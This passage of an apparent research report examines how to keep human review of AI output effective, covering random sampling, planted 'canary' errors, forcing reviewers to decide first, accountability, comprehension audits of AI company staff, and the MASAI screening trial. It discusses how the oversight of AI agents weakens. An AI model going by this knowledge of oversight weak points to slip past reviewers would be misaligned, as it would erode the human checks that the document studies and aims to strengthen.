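Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Programming is highly exposed to AI and concentrated in those companies, so young programmers would probably have struggled even without AI. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing younger and older workers within the same firm, since high interest rates affect the whole firm. But a firm that is short of money often stops hiring before it dismisses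 anyone, which mainly hurts the young whether or not the firm uses AI.

Even if AI did cause the gap, employment figures are weak evidence of what people learn. One firm might hire half as many juniors and train them better, while another hires as many as ever and has them approve AI output all day. The second firm would look better in the employment figures, although its juniors might never become competent reviewers.

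### The people nobody has tested

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the wider measurement problem a "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use cover millions of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can show whether people are gaining new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper argues that the usual data couldn't show whether AI is eroding learning across society, but it doesn't claim that this is happening.

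Evidence is especially limited for people who supervise AI-to-AI pipelines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually damages the abilities it requires. Their argument extends Bainbridge's and fits some of the evidence, but none of the studies it relies on followed people who spend their days reading one AI system's account of what another has written.

Such people also need a skill that the existing tests don't measure. Before the recruiter can judge a letter, he has to suspect that the summary left something out and decide to open the letter. He might lose that habit of suspicion but still judge letters well, and a test that used full letters wouldn't detect the loss.

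A direct test would randomly assign new recruiters to work from either full applications or AI summaries for a year or more. Researchers would then give both groups the same flawed summaries, recording who opened the originals, and the same full letters to judge. Experienced recruiters would need a separate trial that tested them before and after, because they already have skills they could lose. Both trials would take much longer than an afternoon experiment with fractions, and the software would probably change several times before they finished. The trial of new recruiters would also need a firm still willing to let half of them read every application in full.

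## What keeps human review effective, and when it can be dropped

Most of the remedies researchers have proposed for helping reviewers catch more mistakes change how reviewers spend their existing hours, rather than adding more reviewers. Experiments support some of these remedies, though the gains are usually modest. In some jobs it may be better to have people review less, and the best evidence for this comes from breast cancer screening.

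### Reading a random sample

With 3,000 applications and thirty hours to read them, the haulage recruiter has thirty-six seconds for each. He could instead let the software rank them all and spend half of his time reading a random 150 properly. If a share *q* of the software's results are wrong, the chance that *n* random items include at least one wrong result is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 2% are wrong, each item has a 98% chance of being right, and all 150 are right with a probability of 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore includes a mistake 95% of the time. The total number of applications doesn't appear in the formula, so 150 items would do the same for a pipeline that handles three million. (A sample that makes up a large part of the total does slightly better.)

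The recruiter also has to notice the mistakes he reads. If he notices 70% of them, the effective value of *q* is 1.4%, and his chance of finding at least one falls to 88%. If he finds none, he can be fairly confident that less than about 2.8% of the results are wrong, but not that all are right.

Checking a sample corrects few errors by itself. If 60 of the 3,000 results are wrong, the recruiter will read roughly three of those and notice that two are wrong. This helps most if the two errors share a cause, such as the summariser leaving out work people did without holding the job title. The firm could then fix the summariser and run all 3,000 applications again.

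Sampling is much worse at finding rare mistakes, however serious they are. If the software invents a driving licence in one application in 10,000, a sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including such an application. To raise that to 95%, the recruiter would have to read about 30,000 applications, which would take 3,000 hours. He would do better to check the licence of everyone the firm is about to hire. But targeted checks find only the kinds of mistake somebody has already thought of, so a firm also needs to read some applications at random.

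### Planting errors

The 70% in that calculation is a guess unless someone measures it. Airports measure how often screeners spot weapons by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in AI output in the same way, and call these errors "canaries". A reviewer who misses several might need a break, a different task or more training.

A firm can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones there are. Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, and 21 real ones. There were probably about 30 real errors, so she missed about nine. With only 20 planted errors, however, her true detection rate could be from about 50% to 85%. The estimate is also reliable only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and a firm can't plant a kind of mistake it doesn't know its software makes.

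Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people search less carefully for things they seldom find. In the visual search experiment, people did well when half of the displays contained a target. But if 1% of real items have errors, a firm would have to add 980 faulty items to every 1,000 real ones to reach that share, which would nearly double the reading. Adding 50 would bring the share to about 6%, and there is little evidence on whether that is enough when people review AI-written text.

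In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, which shows that planted errors can reveal a lot about attention. But this was a single test, and it did not examine whether planting errors regularly improves anyone's work. Staff may also see the practice as surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

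### Deciding before the answer appears

Software can reduce anchoring by making people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, about 75% of which were right. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to decide first, wait thirty seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

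| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also relied slightly less on the AI when it was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait.

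People also trusted and liked the AI less in the conditions where they handled its mistakes better. A firm that chooses software based on staff preference may therefore end up with the least safe version. The designs were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much interruption can make people perform worse.

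Requiring reviewers to write a reason for each decision may work better. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were deliberately bad, including one that cited invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones, while those who also had to write a reason accepted 41%. The students who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the good suggestions (86%, against 81%), so they had not just become more suspicious of everything.

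But the written reasons were often shallow, and some students didn't know enough about the subject to recognise a bad suggestion. Having to write something may have helped mainly by slowing them down. Half of the suggestions were bad, far more than a recruiter would see. A recruiter who spent a minute justifying each of 585 refusals would need almost ten hours, and by the end his reasons would probably all look alike.

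AI advice can sway people even when they already have an opinion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' estimates with and without AI advice, and found that the advice moved them about halfway from their own figure towards the AI's. For example, an expert whose own estimate was 20% would answer about 30% if the AI suggested 40%. They moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible if both estimates are about equally good, but it also means that when the AI makes a large error, about half of it ends up in the expert's answer.

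Reviewers can also commit to a method or a set of criteria before they see results. In the research workflow described in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), people approve the method of an AI-assisted study before anyone sees the results, so they can't choose a method because they like its answer. Similarly, the recruiter could write down what the job requires before he sees a ranking. The paper reports fewer failures with this workflow, but the study did not record how long people spent on each approval or what they looked at, so their attention may not have been the reason.

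### Having to answer for a decision

People might also check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable.

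Making people accountable didn't work as well on professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found that making airline pilots accountable during simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who *felt* accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so an employer can't assume that telling people they are responsible will have the same result, especially with professional pilots, who probably feel responsible already.

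Accountability also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a study of 40 people working with an AI agent, those who expected to justify their strategy were slower. According to research cited in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, accountability can also make decisions worse, because people may try to guess what the person judging them wants. If the recruiter's manager chose the ranking software, the recruiter may find it easier to defend a bad decision that followed the ranking than a good one that ignored it.

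### Working without AI, and from the original

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI do the underlying task without it at regular intervals, or rotate between aided and unaided work, to preserve their skill. Nobody knows how much unaided work is enough. Based on the two colonoscopy studies, long unaided periods may work better than switching between aided and unaided days, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

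The order in which people read a summary and its source also matters. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with AI summaries of product reviews. The summary influenced people's ratings more when they saw it before the reviews than when they saw it after them, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either order. The usual arrangement, with a link to the original below the summary, may therefore be less useful than showing the original first. However, a recruiter who reads every letter first saves no time from the summaries.

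He can get around this by applying several remedies to the same small set of applications. Suppose he spends six hours a week reading 60 random applications in full, without seeing their scores, and decides whom he would ring before looking at the software's ranking. He would then be practising his own judgement, working from the originals and committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. After two and a half weeks he would also have read the sample of 150. This would take a fifth of his reading time, though no experiment has tested the combination.

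### Changing the job around the reviewer

Many of the other proposals by Mitchell and colleagues concern how an organisation manages review rather than what reviewers see on screen. An employer could make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving an item, drop targets for the number they clear, and enforce breaks. It could group an agent's related actions so that a person judges them together, and require approval only for actions that need human judgement. It could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews getting faster while the approval rate stays the same.

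Unlike asking people to concentrate, some of these measures still work when people are tired. A reviewer can't skip a break that the software enforces, and a planted error reveals poor attention even if the reviewer is unaware of it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to use several measures at once. They drew their list from earlier research on people and machines, and have not tested the measures together on people who oversee AI agents.

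They discuss the objection that better explanations and records of what an agent did would solve the problem without reorganising anyone's work. They reply that people rarely examine explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it provides explanations. The meal experiment supports this reply, since participants saw an explanation with every suggestion and still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

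### Asking staff to explain the work

A software company can't tell from an approved change whether anyone understood it. To find out, Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent experts working inside an AI company choose a piece of research or software and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it for perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Nobody has to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, because the whole field understands that poorly.

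A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of everything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its right to release anything. Teams can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for what they didn't know.

The same sampling arithmetic applies to the audits. If teams fail to understand 10% of their work, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5%, the same chance requires 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the auditors' initial training. Each audit would therefore take about 45 hours of auditors' time, and people expert enough to do it, who could work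 at the company themselves, are scarce.

No company has tried the audits, and the paper's two worked examples are fictional. A company that pauses its releases falls behind rivals that don't, so it will be tempted to make the questions easier. Bodkin and colleagues think legal requirements would be the strongest protection against this. They also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, although neither agreement covers testing what staff understand.

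Staff could also rehearse for an audit. Short notice and follow-up questions should make this harder, and auditors are supposed to look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. Rehearsal seems less serious here than in a school exam, because an engineer who spends three days studying the code ends up understanding it, though by then the company may have been using the code for months.

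A more basic limit is that people can understand their work and still be wrong about the world. The developer of the route planner might explain her holiday code perfectly without knowing that Scotland has different holidays. An audit would catch the mistake only if the auditor knew about those holidays, or if defending her assumptions in detail made her doubt them.

### The case for fewer reviewers

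These remedies apply only when a person should review the work, which is not always the case. Review can cause delays, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, and people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Gaube and colleagues support human oversight but warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. Reviewing easy cases also leaves reviewers less time for hard ones.

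The most thorough test of this argument comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard screening or screening with AI support. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

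*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% cut, which is close to the measured 44% reduction in reading workload.

Such a reduction would be worthless if radiologists missed more cancers, so the main test was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis, reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

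| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes it as "fewer missed cancer cases". The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true rate could be about a third lower or nearly a fifth higher with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The improvement in the share of cancers found was statistically significant.

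It's less clear how much the additional detections helped. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have made them easier to treat, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. More years of follow-up would help settle this.

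MASAI also kept a radiologist for every mammogram, so it supports dropping only the second reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by the review of ten years of research, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). That is good evidence that AI can match radiologists at finding cancers, but it doesn't show what would happen to a screening programme, or to radiologists' skills, if no radiologist read mammograms for ten years.

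### Would it be safe in hiring or peer review?

MASAI's researchers could show that the change was safe because they had three things:

1. They could measure mistakes. Most missed cancers that grow quickly cause symptoms within a couple of years, and Swedish hospitals diagnose them whether or not the screening result was normal.
2. They compared the new system with the old one in a randomised trial. They also checked its safety partway through, using results from the first 80,033 women.
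3. They kept people where a mistake was most likely to be costly. Two radiologists still read the highest-risk mammograms, and one read all the others.

Mammograms also have the advantage that breast tissue doesn't change in response to how an AI scores it. Job applicants and paper authors can learn what an AI evaluator scores highly and have a chatbot supply it, so a system that passes a trial this year may do worse next year. A firm would need to keep testing it.

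Hiring meets some of the conditions. The trial of AI interviews in the Philippines randomly assigned applicants and measured how many stayed in the job, and recruiters made the final decisions. It is decent evidence that a firm can hand first interviews for entry-level jobs to AI. Using AI to screen CVs is harder to defend, because a firm doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have done and so can't tell how many good ones it turned away.

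The haulage firm could partly fix this by reading a few low-ranked applications for every vacancy. Suppose 3% of the people it rejects are as good as those on its shortlist. If the recruiter reads 15 rejected applications at random for each vacancy, he has a 37% chance of reading at least one from such a person for one vacancy and a 96% chance over seven. He would learn even more by interviewing some of these applicants and hiring the best. The firm's present arrangement is much riskier than MASAI's because nobody read the application ranked 140th, while a radiologist still read every low-risk mammogram.

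Measuring mistakes is a more basic problem in peer review, because experts often disagree about which papers a conference should accept. A trial could show that an AI system reaches the same decisions as reviewers, but not that those decisions are right. Citations are an imperfect check because they take years to accumulate, and accepted papers attract more of them partly because they were accepted.

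Some parts of a review have answers that people can check, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether a step in a proof follows. A conference could have AI do these checks on a random half of its papers, have experts verify what the AI finds, and see whether reviewers who no longer do the checks catch more of the other problems. If they do, the conference could safely drop the checks from human review and leave people to judge whether a paper is new and important, which authors and reviewers thought AAAI's official AI reviewer did worst.
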